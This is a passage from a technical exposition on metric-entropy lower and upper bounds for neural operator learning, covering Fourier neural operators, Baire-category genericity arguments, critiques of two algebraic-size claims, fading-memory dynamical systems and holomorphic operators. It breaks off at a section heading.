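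For Brownian motion on [0,1], √λ_j = 1/((j − ½)π), so α = 1 and the bound is exp(cε^{−1/2}). Brownian paths have slightly less than half a derivative, and the worst-case bound for a Sobolev ball with s < 1/2 has an exponent above 2, so the average-error bound, with exponent 1/2, is much weaker. Its constants are also poor. The values from the proof give less than one bit at ε = 0.01, 68 bits at 10^{−4}, 17 million bits at 10^{−5} and about 2 × 10^24 bits at 10^{−6}, so the bound excludes nothing at the accuracies that trained models usually reach. The true entropy may be much larger, since the construction uses only one kind of bump.

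### Few parameters, many bits

The exponential bounds are in bits, and the number of real parameters can be far smaller. Schwab, Stein and Zech showed in 2023 that Cε^{−γ} parameters are enough to approximate Lipschitz operators if the activation is a non-standard, super-expressive one. *Data-Complexity of Operator Learning* (Lanthaler, 2024) lists their result next to the exponential lower bound for ReLU networks.

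The number of weights can be algebraic in 1/ε because of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem. We can encode the input by n numbers, accurately enough that the operator's value changes by at most ε/2. For a Sobolev ball, n is of order ε^{−d/s}. This leaves a continuous function of n variables, for which a super-expressive network whose width is of order n² is enough. The number of weights is then at most a power of 1/ε.

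We can estimate how many bits each weight must hold. Suppose the inputs are functions of slope at most 1 and ε = 0.01. Interpolating n = 100 values reproduces an input to within 0.005. For this n, the explicit architecture mentioned earlier, with width 36n(2n + 1) and depth 11, has about 5 × 10^12 weights if the layers are fully connected. Together they must hold at least 2^99 bits, so the average weight needs about 10^17 bits, or 15 petabytes. By the rounding argument for stable models, the product of the weights' range and the network's sensitivity to them must then exceed 2^(10^17).

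The algebraic count is thus consistent with the exponential bound. The network still needs the same information, but super-expressive activations allow it to be stored in the digits of a few numbers. No computer could store such a network, so the result has no practical use for building small models.

Networks with ordinary activations lack this freedom. Suppose a ReLU network with M real weights takes a fixed linear encoding of the input and can approximate every signed sum of hats with error below the hats' height. Then, as with the signed bumps, its VC dimension is at least the number of hats. The VC dimension is also at most of order M², so M ≥ exp(c′ε^{−d/s}) even if the weights have unlimited precision.

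For FNOs, Lanthaler uses stability instead. An FNO with a Lipschitz activation and q parameters of magnitude at most e^q can be rounded to one that takes on the order of q^{d+6} bits to store, with error at most (log q)^{−γ} for any chosen γ. If accuracy ε requires a number of bits exponential in a power of 1/ε, it therefore also requires exponentially many parameters.

### Two claims of algebraic size

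Two papers from 2026 state algebraic parameter counts that seem to contradict these bounds, without relying on unusual activations.

*Quantitative Sobolev Approximation Bounds for Neural Operators* considers an operator G from H^s to H^{s′} that is Lipschitz in the L² norm on a compact set K of inputs with bounded H^s norm. Under some conditions on the smoothness of inputs and outputs, its main theorem states that a neural operator with O(ε^{−d/s}) trainable parameters approximates G on K to within ε. The proof has four steps:

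1. Keep N = O(ε^{−d/s}) coordinates of the input in a basis of Laplacian eigenfunctions, which changes the input by at most order ε in L².
2. Use the Lipschitz property to conclude that the output also changes by at most order ε.
3. Keep at most order N coordinates of the output.
4. Approximate each output coordinate, which is a Lipschitz function of N variables, by a ReLU network.

The first three steps are standard. The fourth relies on the claim that the size of each network is "bounded independently of the projection dimension N". The paper cites Yarotsky's approximation rates for ReLU networks to support this claim, but those rates worsen exponentially with the number of variables. Lipschitz functions of N variables have entropy of order ε^{−N}, and here N grows as ε shrinks.

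The operator G(u) = ‖u‖, with the L² norm, shows the error. A network of bounded size has a bounded number of nonzero weights, so its output depends on only a bounded number of the N coordinates. It therefore gives the same output for the zero function and for a multiple of some eigenfunction whose coordinate it doesn't use. The norm of that multiple is a fixed positive number, so the approximation error is at least half of it however small ε is.

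This example contradicts the fourth step, and signed sums of hats contradict the theorem itself. Let K be the unit ball of H^{s+1}, which is compact in H^s, and let each output be a constant function. Every signed sum of hats then satisfies the theorem's hypotheses with the same constants. By the VC argument, however, a ReLU architecture needs at least exp(cε^{−d/(s+1)}) weights to approximate all of these sums. The same bound holds, with a different c, if the connections may vary with the target.

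The paper claims that its theorem does not conflict with the exponential bounds because it concerns one fixed operator on a compact set with bounded H^s norm, "exactly the additional structure that removes the worst-case obstruction". But the exponential bounds also hold on such sets, so neither compactness nor the norm bound removes the obstruction. Fixing the operator G does not help the proof either, because the constants in the proof depend on G only through bounds that all the hat operators share. Lanthaler and Stuart also construct a single functional that is hard for ReLU networks of every size to approximate. The theorem would follow under the extra hypothesis that each output coordinate has a network of bounded size, but being Lipschitz does not imply this.

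The background section took its polynomial count for the Burgers map from this paper. That count is an application of the theorem, so this argument does not prove it, though the count may still be true. Researchers have proved algebraic counts case by case for several other solution operators of differential equations.

The paper's experiments, which used FNOs of eight sizes trained on the Burgers map with inputs of H¹ norm at most 0.3, are inconclusive. As the number of parameters N rose from 11,633 to 4,277,377, a factor of 368, the best test error fell by a factor of about four. It would have fallen by a factor of 368 at the theorem's rate, and by a factor of 1.6 if it were proportional to 1/log N. The paper attributes the gap to optimisation, since the largest models became unstable in four of five training runs. In any case, an average over 64 test inputs for one operator is weak evidence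 about the worst case over a class.

Mehouachi and Jabari propose giving a neural operator derivatives of its input, including fractional ones, as extra inputs. For an equation of order m whose inputs lie in a ball of H^s, they state an error of order W^{−(s−m)/d} with W parameters, and of order W^{−s/d} if the operator also receives the derivatives up to order m. With d = 1, s = 3, m = 2 and constants set to one, the number of parameters needed for an error of ε = 0.01 would fall from 100 to about 5.

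Their proof shows that the solution operator is Lipschitz as a function of u and its derivatives, and that the input ball has entropy of order ε^{−d/s}. It concludes that ReLU networks with W parameters can approximate Lipschitz functions on such a set with error O(W^{−s/d}). This treats the entropy of the inputs as if it were the entropy of the operators. Applied to the cube [0,1]^10, whose entropy is about 10 log₂(1/(2ε)), the same reasoning would give a parameter count that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, but Lipschitz functions on this cube need order ε^{−10} bits. The correct general statement uses the covering number of the input set instead of its entropy, and the error then decays only like (log W)^{−s/d}.

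Extra input features, such as derivatives of u, do not change this conclusion, because they are functions of u and a model of B bits can still realise at most 2^B operators. If the operators are Lipschitz only in u together with its first m derivatives, the hats give a lower bound with the larger exponent d/(s − m).

Mehouachi and Jabari note that the two rates in their theorem use different norms for the inputs and that the exponents coincide under a common norm, so the theorem does not prove that derivatives help. This caveat concerns the comparison between the rates and does not address the step from input entropy to parameter count. Their paper does not cite the exponential bounds.

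The counting argument refutes the proof, but the rates may still hold, because the theorem is about solution operators of differential equations, and sums of hats are not known to be such operators. A valid proof would have to use more of the equation's structure than the Lipschitz constant, as the results for holomorphic operators do. The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Adding learnable derivatives lowered the error by between 0.5 and 76 per cent in all 40 combinations of four architectures, five data sets and two noise levels.

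### Learning many operators at once

A single model may also have to learn a whole family of operators, for instance the solution maps of an equation for every possible coefficient. The target then takes a description α of the operator and an input u, and returns G[α](u). Weihs and Schaeffer study this problem for the Multiple Neural Operators (MNO) architecture, which has the form

$$\Phi[\alpha](u)(x)=\sum_{p}\sum_{k} l_p(\alpha)\,b_{pk}(u)\,\tau_{pk}(x).$$

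The networks l_p and b_{pk} act on finitely many linear measurements of α and u. The descriptions α are bounded Lipschitz functions of d_W variables, the inputs u are bounded Lipschitz functions of d_U variables, and G is Lipschitz in both α and u.

The best earlier construction for this architecture needed a number of parameters of order

$$\varepsilon^{-\varepsilon^{-\varepsilon^{-d_W}}},$$

which is an exponential level above the count for a single operator. Weihs and Schaeffer reduce it to

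$$\exp\big(C\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^{-\max(d_W,d_U)}\big).$$

Both constructions first approximate the dependence on α by a sum of about ε^{−γ} terms, and then approximate the operator in each term to accuracy δ. In the older proof the errors of all terms add up, so δ has to be as small as ε^{γ+1}. Weihs and Schaeffer choose non-negative coefficients that sum to approximately 1, so the total error is an average of the individual errors and δ can be of order ε.

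They also prove a lower bound of the form exp(cε^{−1/η}) for ReLU networks, with an η that depends on the function spaces. The hat inequality gives a lower bound in bits for every architecture. We can treat the pair (α, u) as one input, and define the distance between two pairs as the larger of the distances between their components. If we can distinguish n₁ descriptions and n₂ inputs, we can distinguish n₁n₂ pairs, each with its own hat. The entropy of the class is therefore at least

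$$\exp\big(c\,(\varepsilon^{-d_W}+\varepsilon^{-d_U})\big),$$

which matches the exponent max(d_W, d_U) of the upper bound up to the logarithm.

Weihs and Schaeffer conclude that learning many operators follows the same scaling laws as learning one. This is true of the exponent, but the number of bits needed is still multiplied by the number of distinguishable operator descriptions. Suppose descriptions and inputs are both functions on [0,1] that start at 0 and have slope at most 1. At ε = 0.01 there are 2^99 distinguishable descriptions, and an operator for each of them needs at least 2^99 bits. The family needs at least 2^198 bits, which equals the sum of the separate bounds for the individual operators, so sharing one model does not reduce the lower bound for this worst-case class.

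Weihs and Schaeffer also analyse a simpler model, a DeepONet that takes α and u together as one input, and find essentially the same rates as for MNO. In earlier experiments, MNO was much more accurate. Worst-case bounds over all Lipschitz families cannot explain that difference, because they depend on the size of the class and not on what the operators in a real family have in common.

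## One fixed operator and generic operators

The exponential bound for Lip₁(K) applies to the whole class, but a user usually wants only one operator, such as the solution map of Burgers' equation at a given viscosity. The counting argument gives no lower bound for a single target G, because the class {G} has covering number 1 and entropy 0 at every accuracy. A decoder that always returns G reproduces it exactly without reading any bits. Lanthaler raises this objection right after proving the exponential bounds.

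Lanthaler answers it by fixing the models before the target. Let Φ₁, Φ₂, … be a sequence of quantised architectures, where Φ_n takes n bits and realises a set Σ_n of at most 2^n operators. Such a sequence is a plan for scaling up a model. It approximates G at the rate ε_n if some constant M satisfies

$$\min_{\Phi\in\Sigma_n}\|G-\Phi\|\;\le\;M\,\varepsilon_n\qquad\text{for all }n.$$

The sequence cannot depend on G, although M can. A sequence with one particular operator built in approximates that operator exactly, so the question is how large a set of operators a given sequence can approximate well.

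### A small ball contains a copy of the whole class

Write A for Lip₁(K), and let E_M be the set of operators in A that satisfy the inequality above with the constant M. Suppose that E_M contains a small ball, meaning every operator in A within some distance δ of an operator G₀. For any G in A, consider the mixture

$$\Big(1-\frac{\delta}{3}\Big)G_0+\frac{\delta}{3}\,G .$$

For any G in A, the mixture (1 − δ/3)G₀ + (δ/3)G belongs to A because A is convex. Operators in A have values between −1 and 1, so G and G₀ are at most 2 apart, and the mixture lies within 2δ/3 of G₀. The small ball around G₀ therefore contains a copy of A scaled by δ/3.

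For each n, 2^n balls of radius Mε_n cover E_M and hence this copy. Enlarging everything by 3/δ gives a cover of A itself, so

$$H\big(A;\,3M\varepsilon_n/\delta\big)\;\le\;n\qquad\text{for all }n.$$

With δ = 0.03, for example, a sequence that approximates every operator near G₀ to within Mε_n can be used to approximate every operator in A to within 100Mε_n. When K is a Sobolev ball, the entropy of A is at least exp(cε^{−d/s}), so the inequality forces ε_n to be at least of order (log n)^{−s/d}. If ε_n tends to zero faster than that, E_M contains no ball, however large M is.

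The argument needs convexity. Grohs, Klotz and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Rate Distortion Theory and Deep Learning*, give an example of what can happen without it. Let e₁, e₂, … be an orthonormal basis, and let the class consist of 0 and the points x_m = (log₂(m+1))^{−s} e_m. With n bits, the worst-case error over this class is of order n^{−s}. Yet a single sequence of codes, which lists the first 2^n points, reproduces each x_m exactly as soon as n ≥ log₂(m+1). A small ball around x₁ contains no other point of the class, so it gives no information about the rest of the class.

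### Baire category

A subset of A is meagre if it lies in a countable union of closed sets that contain no ball. A property is generic if it holds for all operators outside some meagre set. By the Baire category theorem, a meagre set in a compact metric space contains no ball, so operators with a generic property lie arbitrarily close to every operator in A.

Each E_M is closed, because it is an intersection of finite unions of closed balls. The operators that the sequence approximates at the rate ε_n form the union of the sets E_M over M = 1, 2, 3, …. If ε_n tends to zero faster than (log n)^{−s/d}, this union is meagre. A sequence of models fixed in advance therefore fails to reach such a rate for a generic Lipschitz operator on a Sobolev ball. When d = s = 1, the threshold rate is 1/log n, and increasing the memory from 13 million bits to 13 trillion lowers it by a factor of only 1.8.

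The same proof works for the average error, because Lip₁(X) is also compact and convex in L^p(μ). If the standard deviations √λ_j of the input coordinates are at least of order j^{−α}, the limiting rate is (log n)^{−(α+1)}. For Brownian inputs, α = 1 and the rate is (log n)^{−2}.

Lanthaler also proves an algebraic version. If a compact convex class has entropy at least of order ε^{−1/γ}, no fixed sequence approximates its generic members faster than n^{−γ}. For the unit ball of H^s, this rate is n^{−s/d}. The result also applies to some families of solution operators, such as those of Darcy flow. There, the map from the coefficient a to the solution depends linearly on the source f, so the maps for all f in the unit ball of H^s form a convex family. Its entropy is at least of order ε^{−d/(s+2)} if K contains a = 1. So no fixed sequence approximates the solution operator for a generic source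 faster than n^{−(s+2)/d}. With d = 2 and s = 1, this rate is n^{−3/2}, which is a mild restriction, but it applies to operators that come from a differential equation.

A countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so a generic Lipschitz operator is hard for countably many sequences of models at once. In particular, it is hard for every sequence that has a finite description, such as a computer program, because only countably many do. No program can describe the decoder that has the target built in, because a generic operator has no finite description.

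### From bits to the parameters of an FNO

For Fourier neural operators (FNOs), Lanthaler counts real parameters instead of bits. To return a number, an FNO averages its last layer over the domain. An operator G is approximable at the logarithmic rate γ if there are FNOs with at most q parameters, none larger than e^q in absolute value, whose worst-case errors on K are of order (log q)^{−γ}. The depth, number of channels and frequency cut-off may depend on G, but the activation is fixed and Lipschitz.

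To apply the result about bits, we need one quantised model that can imitate all these FNOs. Lanthaler's quantisation lemma constructs it as follows.

1. An FNO with q parameters has at most q layers, q channels and a cut-off of at most q. After padding with zeros, it is a special case of the FNO of the same depth with exactly q channels and cut-off q. That network has at most 5 · 2^d q^{d+3} parameters.
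2. At depth L, changing every parameter by η changes the output by at most η times a factor of order (L+2)(2qe^q)^{L+2}(2q)^{d/2}. The logarithm of this factor is at most of order q², so about q² bits per parameter keep the rounding error below (log q)^{−γ}.
3. The total is of order q^{d+5} bits, and a further log₂ q bits record the depth. Lanthaler allows q^{d+6} bits, which is more than enough.

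This allowance is very generous. For Li and colleagues' two-dimensional FNO, q^{d+6} is about 9 × 10^44, while 32-bit storage takes 13 million bits. The excess hardly affects a logarithmic rate, because log(q^{d+6}) is only d + 6 times log q.

If FNOs approximate G at the rate γ, so do the quantised models, with n = q^{d+6} bits. By the Baire argument, the operators that FNOs approximate at this rate form a meagre set whenever γ > s/d. So for a generic Lipschitz functional on the unit ball of H^s and any exponent a < d/s, there are arbitrarily small ε for which an FNO needs more than exp(ε^{−a}) parameters to reach error ε.

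The limit e^q on the parameters is mild. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10^38, which is less than e^89, so every FNO with at least 89 32-bit parameters satisfies it. Lanthaler notes that the limit could be as high as exp(q^c) for any fixed c. Some limit is necessary for the proof because unrestricted real parameters can hold unlimited information, as in the three-parameter network that Mao and Xu describe.

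### One functional that is hard for every ReLU network

Lanthaler and Stuart prove a bound for a fixed target operator, where the architecture may depend on that operator. Their models have the form Φ(ℒu), where ℒ is any linear map from functions to finitely many numbers and Φ is a ReLU network with real weights of any size. The size of a model is the number of nonzero weights and biases in Φ, so the encoder ℒ does not add to it.

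Their assumption on the input set is that K contains an infinite-dimensional cube, consisting of all functions

$$u=A\sum_{j\ge1}j^{-\alpha}\,y_j\,e_j,\qquad 0\le y_j\le1,$$

for some A > 0 and α > 1. The e_j have norm 1, and bounded linear functionals must be able to read off each coordinate y_j. A ball in a smoothness space contains such a cube if α is large enough. For the unit ball of H^s with distances in L², the trigonometric functions give one for every α > 1 with α > s/d + 1/2. The input set in Liu and Shen's example is itself a cube of this kind.

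Under this assumption, for every whole number r ≥ 1 and every δ > 0 there is a single functional G on K, with r continuous derivatives with respect to its input, such that every model with error at most ε has size at least

$$\exp\!\big(c\,\varepsilon^{-1/((\alpha+1+\delta)r)}\big)$$

for all sufficiently small ε. This does not contradict the zero-entropy objection, because the theorem restricts the kind of model. A ReLU network cannot have G built in. A network with one extra neuron that computes G would need a single weight.

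The proof starts from the fact that, for each dimension D, there is a function with r derivatives on [0,1]^D that no ReLU network with fewer than ε^{−γD/r} weights approximates to within ε, where γ > 0 is a universal constant. Lanthaler and Stuart place this function on the first D coordinates of the cube. On those coordinates the encoder is a matrix, and absorbing it into the network multiplies the size by at most 4D.

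Rescaling costs more. Reading off y_j multiplies changes in u by up to about D^α, and a change in u can affect all D coordinates together, so the r-th derivative can grow by a factor of D^{r(α+1)}. Dividing the function by this factor restores the bound on the derivatives, but it also makes the function easier to approximate. The remaining lower bound is roughly

$$\big(D^{r(\alpha+1)}\,\varepsilon\big)^{-\gamma D/r}.$$

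For fixed D this is a power of 1/ε, but it becomes exponential if D grows like ε^{−1/((α+1)r)}. Lanthaler and Stuart obtain one functional for all ε by taking a weighted sum of the hard functions for different dimensions. The weights cause the small loss δ in the exponent.

The hats from the previous section could not replace the cube here. If their centres are linearly independent, a single linear functional can take any prescribed values at all of them, so a free encoder could store every sign. Lanthaler and Stuart leave open whether a bound of this kind can be stated directly in terms of the entropy of K.

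The exponent is smaller than the one for the whole class. For d = s = 1 and r = 1, it is just below 0.4, while the entropy of Lip₁(K) has exponent 1. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 550 weights for r = 1 and about 12 for r = 2. The theorem therefore describes growth as ε → 0 and does not rule out any model of practical size.

The result covers PCA-Net, DeepONet and NOMAD, because the value of their output at a fixed point is a ReLU network applied to linear measurements of u. Using a nonlinear decoder therefore does not avoid the bound. The same argument does not apply directly to the FNO, since even a tiny FNO can compute u ↦ ∫max(u, 0) dx, which does not depend on only finitely many linear measurements. But on a grid with N points per direction, an FNO becomes an ordinary ReLU network of size at most about N^{2d} times its number of parameters. Lanthaler and Stuart conclude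 that either the number of parameters or N must be exponentially large.

### Generic operators and typical operators

A generic property holds outside a meagre set, but a meagre set can have probability 1. For example, in [0,1], list the rational numbers and put an open interval of length 2^{−j−k} around the j-th one. For each k, these intervals form a dense open set of total length at most 2^{−k}. The numbers that belong to this set for every k form a set of length zero, and the remaining numbers form a meagre set of length 1.

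The Baire argument also shows only that a generic operator's error exceeds any given multiple of ε_n for infinitely many n, not for all large n. Suppose that Σ_n consists of the centres of the best cover of A by 2^n balls centred in A. For any positive numbers η_n and each N, the operators within η_n of Σ_n for some n ≥ N form a dense open set. A generic operator belongs to all these sets, so its error is below η_n for infinitely many n, even if η_n is much smaller than ε_n.

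Grohs and colleagues had already used the Baire category theorem in 2020 to find, for every sequence of codes on a closed, bounded, convex class, one element that it cannot code at a better rate than the optimal one for the class. They then proved a probabilistic result for Sobolev and Besov balls that are compact in L². It uses a probability distribution on the ball that does not depend on the code. For any a < d/s, a code of n bits reproduces a random function to within ε with probability at most

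$$2^{\,n-c\,\varepsilon^{-a}}$$

for all small ε. If the code is 100 bits short of cε^{−a}, its chance of success is below 10^{−30}. The proof shows that every ball of radius ε has probability at most 2^{−cε^{−a}} and adds up the probabilities of 2^n balls. A similar bound holds for quantised networks with W nonzero weights, where a constant times W log²W takes the place of n. It holds for every training method.

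The distribution must not depend on the code. Otherwise one could put all the probability on a single function that the code reproduces badly. No single function can have positive probability either, because a decoder could always return that function.

The following construction gives a similar distribution on Lip₁(K). For each scale h = 2⁻ᵏ, k = 1, 2, 3, …, choose as many points of K as possible at pairwise distances of at least 2h, put a hat of height h over each, and add the hats with independent random signs. Let G be a weighted average of these sums, with the weight wₖ of the k-th sum proportional to 1/k². Then G belongs to Lip₁(K). Now fix a model Φ and all the signs except those at one scale. Two different sign patterns at that scale give operators that differ by 2wₖh at some centre, so if wₖh > ε, at most one pattern brings G within ε of Φ.

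For a Sobolev ball K and any a < d/s, the probability that a given architecture of n bits can approximate G to within ε is therefore at most 2^{n − exp(cε^{−a})} for small ε. Setting ε = (log n)^{−γ} with γ > s/d gives probabilities with a finite sum. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, the error exceeds (log n)^{−γ} for all but finitely many n. For the best covers, generic operators lack this property, so the operators that have it form a meagre set of probability 1.

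Both notions allow every operator with a finite description to be an exception, because these operators form a countable set, which is meagre and has probability zero under any distribution that gives no single operator positive probability. This set includes the Burgers solution map at viscosity 0.1 and the Darcy map for any source given by a formula. Neither the Baire argument nor the random construction rules out that all of these operators have small accurate models. Some may still be hard, since Lanthaler and Stuart prove that individual hard functionals exist, but they constructed theirs to be hard, and it does not come from a differential equation. In the same paper they prove that models of algebraic size suffice for the solution operators of Hamilton–Jacobi equations, using the equation's structure instead of the Lipschitz constant.

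## Operator classes with smaller entropy

The exponential bound for Lipschitz operators relies on hats that we can switch on or off independently. In a narrower class, the values at some inputs constrain the values at others, so there are fewer independent choices to encode.

An upper bound on entropy may leave room for a small model, but it does not prove that one exists. For example, Lanthaler and Stuart constructed a functional that only exponentially large ReLU networks can approximate, even though the class containing only this functional has zero entropy. To show that small networks suffice for a class, we therefore need a construction as well as an entropy estimate.

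### Linear time-invariant systems

A linear time-invariant system turns an input sequence x, with x[t] = 0 for t < 0, into the output

$$y[t]=\sum_{\tau\ge0}k[\tau]\,x[t-\tau].$$

The numbers k[0], k[1], … are the system's impulse response, which is its output when the input is 1 at time 0 and 0 at all other times. They determine the output for every input. Hutter, Gül and Bölcskei (2021), in *Metric Entropy Limits on Recurrent Neural Network Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, consider all systems with |k[t]| ≤ ae^{−bt} for fixed a, b > 0. They define the distance between two systems as the largest ℓ² norm of the difference between their outputs over all inputs with Σx[t]² = 1. The set of systems is compact because k decays, even though the set of inputs is not compact.

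The distance is at most Σ|k[t] − k̃[t]|. A code can therefore store the first M values of k, rounded to multiples of δ = ε/(2M), and drop the rest. Rounding adds at most ε/2 to the error, and so does dropping the tail if M is (1/b) ln(1/ε) plus a constant. The t-th value takes about log₂(ae^{−bt}/δ) bits, which falls linearly in t. Since M is of order log(1/ε) and each value takes at most order log(1/ε) bits, the entropy is at most of order log²(1/ε).

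For the lower bound, we feed in a single 1. The two outputs are then k and k̃, so each |k[t] − k̃[t]| is at most the distance between the systems. A ball of radius ε therefore confines each k[t] to an interval of length 2ε, and a cover needs at least

$$\prod_{t\ge0}\Big\lceil\frac{a\,e^{-bt}}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil$$

balls. The logarithm of this product is again of order log²(1/ε). Hutter and colleagues credit the order to Zames and Owen.

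Suppose that |k[t]| ≤ 2^{−t}. At ε = 0.01 the product is 91 million, so every code has at least 27 bits, and the code above has 72. At ε = 0.0001 the lower bound is 97 bits, and the code above has 200.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) can use the same 72 bits. At each time step t, it applies the same ReLU network to the input x[t] and a stored vector h[t−1] to produce the output y[t] and the next vector h[t]. Hutter and colleagues construct an RNN in which h holds the last M − 1 inputs. At every step, the network shifts them by one place, drops the oldest and inserts the newest. It carries each input x through the ReLU as the pair max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), like the FNO that represents the identity operator.

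The weights that do this are 0, 1 or −1 and are the same for every system. Only the M output weights, which are the rounded values of k, depend on the target, so describing the network takes no more bits than the code. RNNs of this kind therefore attain the entropy of the class up to a constant factor.

Some members of the class need much smaller networks. The system with k[t] = 2^{−t} satisfies y[t] = y[t−1]/2 + x[t]. An RNN that stores its last output realises this system exactly with a few weights, however small ε is. More generally, Hutter and colleagues show that an RNN can realise any linear difference equation with constant coefficients using a number of weights proportional to the number of coefficients.

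### Nonlinear systems with fading memory

Pan, Hutter and Bölcskei (2024), in *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, drop linearity. Their inputs are sequences with |x[t]| ≤ D. The systems are causal, so the output depends only on present and past inputs, and time-invariant, so delaying the input delays the output. They return zero for the zero input, and they satisfy

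$$|(Gx)[t]-(Gy)[t]|\;\le\;\sup_{\tau\ge0}\,w[\tau]\,\big|x[t-\tau]-y[t-\tau]\big| .$$

The weights w[0] ≥ w[1] ≥ … tend to zero and fix how quickly the system forgets.

By time invariance, the rule that computes the output at time 0 from the past determines the whole system. This rule is a Lipschitz functional on a box whose side in direction τ is 2Dw[τ], so the hats from the Lipschitz case apply. Their number gives the lower bound

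$$H(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\prod_{\tau\ge0}\Big\lceil\frac{D\,w[\tau]}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil-1 .$$

For w[τ] = 2^{−τ} and D = 1, this is the same product as for the linear systems, but here the number of bits is at least the product itself rather than its logarithm. At ε = 0.01, a linear system needs at least 27 bits and a nonlinear one at least 91 million.

Pan and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form with larger constants. The growth of the entropy therefore depends on the weights:

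- If w[τ] = ae^{−bτ}, the entropy grows roughly like (1/ε)^{ln(1/ε)/(2b)}. The exponent itself increases as ε shrinks. For b = ln 2 it is 3.3 at ε = 0.01 and 6.6 at ε = 0.0001.
- If w[τ] = q(1+τ)^{−p}, about ε^{−1/p} past inputs matter, and the logarithm of the entropy is of order ε^{−1/p}. The entropy is exponential again. For p = q = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is about 8 × 10^52 bits.

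### Order, type and generalised dimension

For function classes, the exponent γ in H ≈ ε^{−γ} describes the growth of the entropy well. For both classes of fading-memory systems this exponent is infinite, although one class is vastly larger than the other. Pan and colleagues therefore describe growth by three numbers. A class has order κ and type λ, both positive whole numbers, if

$$\mathfrak d=\limsup_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac{\log_2^{(\kappa+1)}N(\varepsilon)}{\big(\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{\lambda}}$$

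is positive and finite. Here N(ε) is the covering number and log₂^{(κ+1)} means taking the logarithm κ + 1 times. The limit 𝔡 is the generalised dimension. The order counts how many logarithms bring the entropy down to a power of log(1/ε), the type is that power, and 𝔡 is the constant in front.

| Class | Order | Type | Generalised dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit ball of H^s, error in L² | 1 | 1 | d/s |
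| Fading memory, w[τ] = ae^{−bτ} | 1 | 2 | 1/(2b log₂ e) |
| Fading memory, w[τ] = q(1+τ)^{−p} | 2 | 1 | 1/p |
| 1-Lipschitz functionals on the unit ball of H^s | 2 | 1 | d/s |

The linear systems fall below this scale, because log H divided by log(1/ε) tends to zero for them.

RNNs attain all three numbers for both fading-memory classes. The network again stores the last T inputs, where T + 1 is the number of weights w[τ] above a multiple of ε. The construction places a grid on the box of stored inputs and assigns each grid point a piecewise linear spike that equals 1 at that point and 0 at all others. A ReLU network computes one spike of n variables with at most 60n − 28 nonzero weights, all equal to 1 or −1. The output is the sum of the spikes, each multiplied by the target's rounded value at its grid point. Such an RNN is a lookup table with interpolation, so its size is close to the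 number of grid points.

This notion of optimality is coarse. For exponentially fading memory, an RNN whose size exceeds the entropy by a factor of ε^{−100} would still have the right order, type and dimension. For polynomially fading memory, an RNN with exp(100ε^{−1/p}) bits would too.

### Holomorphic operators

A map between complex spaces is holomorphic if it has a complex derivative at every point. Hats are not holomorphic, because a holomorphic map on a connected domain cannot vanish on an open set without vanishing everywhere. Hoang, Wang and Zech (2026), in *Minimax Operator Learning for Holomorphic Maps between Hilbert Spaces*, estimate how much this rigidity reduces the entropy. Their inputs have the form

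$$u=\sum_{j\ge1}c_j\,j^{-\alpha}\,\psi_j,\qquad -1\le c_j\le1,\quad \alpha>1,$$

where the ψ_j form a basis. The target operators extend holomorphically to a complex neighbourhood of this set. On a fixed part of that neighbourhood, the outputs satisfy a common bound in a norm that multiplies the j-th output coefficient by j^β, with β > 0. So α measures the smoothness of the inputs and β that of the outputs.

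For every r, Lanthaler and Stuart found hard functionals with r continuous derivatives on a similar cube of inputs. Holomorphy is a stronger condition than any finite number of derivatives because of the size of the complex neighbourhood. Moving c_j by order j^α into the complex plane changes u by only a bounded amount, so the operator extends much further in the later variables than in the earlier ones.

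In one variable, a function that extends analytically to an ellipse around [−1, 1] whose half-axes sum to ρ has Legendre coefficients that decay roughly like ρ^{−n}, where n is the degree. When ρ is of order j^α, each degree in c_j contributes a factor of about j^{−α}. Products of Legendre polynomials in the variables c_j form an orthonormal basis if the c_j are independent and uniform. Hoang and colleagues use a single ordering of these products for the whole class, in which the i-th coefficient is at most Ci^{−α′} for any chosen α′ < α.

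For operators that return a number, the code then works as follows:

1. Keep the first N coefficients. The mean squared error of the truncation is at most of order Σ_{i>N} i^{−2α′}, or N^{1−2α′}. An error of order ε therefore requires N to be of order ε^{−1/(α′−1/2)}.
2. Round every coefficient to the same precision ε/√N, which is of order N^{−α′}.
3. The i-th coefficient takes about α′ log₂(N/i) bits plus a constant. Because the sum of log₂(N/i) over all i ≤ N is at most N log₂ e, the code has order N bits in total.

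Giving larger coefficients more bits avoids a logarithmic factor, as in the code for a Sobolev ball. The code also does not have to record which polynomials it uses, since their ordering is the same for every target.

If the outputs are functions, each Legendre coefficient is itself a function, and the code spends bits on its smoothness too. For every τ > 0, Hoang and colleagues obtain

$$c\,\varepsilon^{-1/\kappa}\;\le\;H(\varepsilon)\;\le\;C\,\varepsilon^{-1/\kappa-\tau}.$$

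The exponent κ is min{α − 1/2, β} for the root mean squared error and min{α − 1, β} for the worst-case error. If the outputs are numbers, κ does not depend on β. For α = 2, holomorphic functionals have worst-case entropy of order ε^{−1}, up to the small loss τ. For Lipschitz functionals on the same inputs, with an orthonormal basis and distances in the corresponding Hilbert norm, the hat functions give an entropy lower bound of exp(cε^{−2/3}) bits.

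Affine operators alone give the lower bound. If α − 1/2 ≤ β, the functionals u ↦ δΣ ±⟨u, ψ̃_i⟩ over i ≤ N, which add up the first N input coefficients with arbitrary signs, have entropy of order ε^{−1/(α−1/2)} under the root mean squared error. If β < α − 1/2, constant maps suffice, as in the operator families indexed by functions. The nonlinear members of the class thus raise the exponent by at most τ.

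This class has small models as well as an entropy bound. Truncating the expansion to N real coefficients gives a model with error of order N^{−κ+τ}. Herrmann, Schwab and Zech proved this rate for neural networks that approximate the Legendre polynomials. Hoang and colleagues use the same entropy estimates to derive minimax sample rates.

Darcy flow shows how much the choice of class matters. Suppose the equation is posed on a two-dimensional torus with a smooth source, and the diffusion coefficient a varies around a fixed positive background with Fourier coefficients that decay like |k|^{−5}. By the conditions of Hoang and colleagues, the solution operator then belongs to a holomorphic class with κ arbitrarily close to 1 for the root mean squared error in L², so it has a polynomial model with about ε^{−1} coefficients. The same operator also belongs to the Lipschitz class, whose entropy is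 exponential.

### Operators that act through finitely many coordinates

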